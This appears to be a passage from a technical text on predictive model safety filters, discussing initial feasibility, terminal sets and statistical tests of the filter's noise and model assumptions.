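The theorem assumes that the first optimization problem is feasible. In the scalar example with 660 measurements, a machine that starts at 0.65 has no certificate, even though it is well inside its limit of 1, because the nominal state may not exceed 0.60. The engineer can move the machine, lengthen the horizon if the terminal set is the obstacle, or accept a lower probability level. Softening the constraints would let the filter start but lose the guarantee. The first problem must also be feasible after a computer restart, because the filter loses its stored nominal state and has to begin a new run from the measured state.

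An uncertain starting state is easier to handle. Muntwiler and colleagues include its covariance in the error from the beginning. In the scalar example without sensor noise, an initial standard deviation of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.47 at step 0, 0.33 at step 1 and 0.28 at step 2, after which the radius approaches the usual 0.27.

The assumption also covers the terminal set. The origin alone works as the terminal set if the nominal machine can rest there within the tightened limits. An aeroplane cannot rest at a point in flight, so it would need another set, such as one around a steady circling flight.

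### What data can test

PMPSC produces data for testing its assumptions while it runs, because the error x − z is available at every step. In one minute (600 steps), about 12 errors should lie outside the 98% set. If the true standard deviation of the noise is 1.5 times the assumed value, about 73 will. The differences between measured and predicted next states are more informative. With 300 of them, a correlation above about 0.12 between successive values is unlikely to be due to chance. The additional push beyond 0.5 would show up clearly after about 16 visits to that region.

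| Assumption | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and size of the noise | Prediction errors, count of errors outside the tube | Later changes in conditions |
| Independence in time | Correlation of successive prediction errors | Effects that last longer than the recording |
| Gaussian tails | Frequency of large prediction errors | Events too rare to appear in the data |
| Linear model | Prediction errors compared across regions | Regions that the machine has not visited |
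| Prior | Repeat the regression with a wider prior | Directions in which the data carry no information |
| Input limits | Measurement on a test bench | Wear, or a weak battery |
| Sensor noise | Comparison with a better sensor | Sensor faults during operation |
| Feasible start and terminal set | Calculation before the run | Errors in the model behind the calculation |

Tail probabilities are very hard to verify by testing. If an event never occurs in N independent trials, its probability may still be as high as about 3/N. A 98% guarantee for one hour permits a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Confirming this without assuming a distribution would take about 150 hours of operation under unchanged conditions, with no error outside the tube.

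Regions without data are a particular problem for a learner because, as the tube shrinks, the filter lets the machine into states it has never visited. The learner may steer toward those states because the reward is higher there. Tests on earlier episodes then give little evidence of the model's accuracy in the states where the machine will spend its time.
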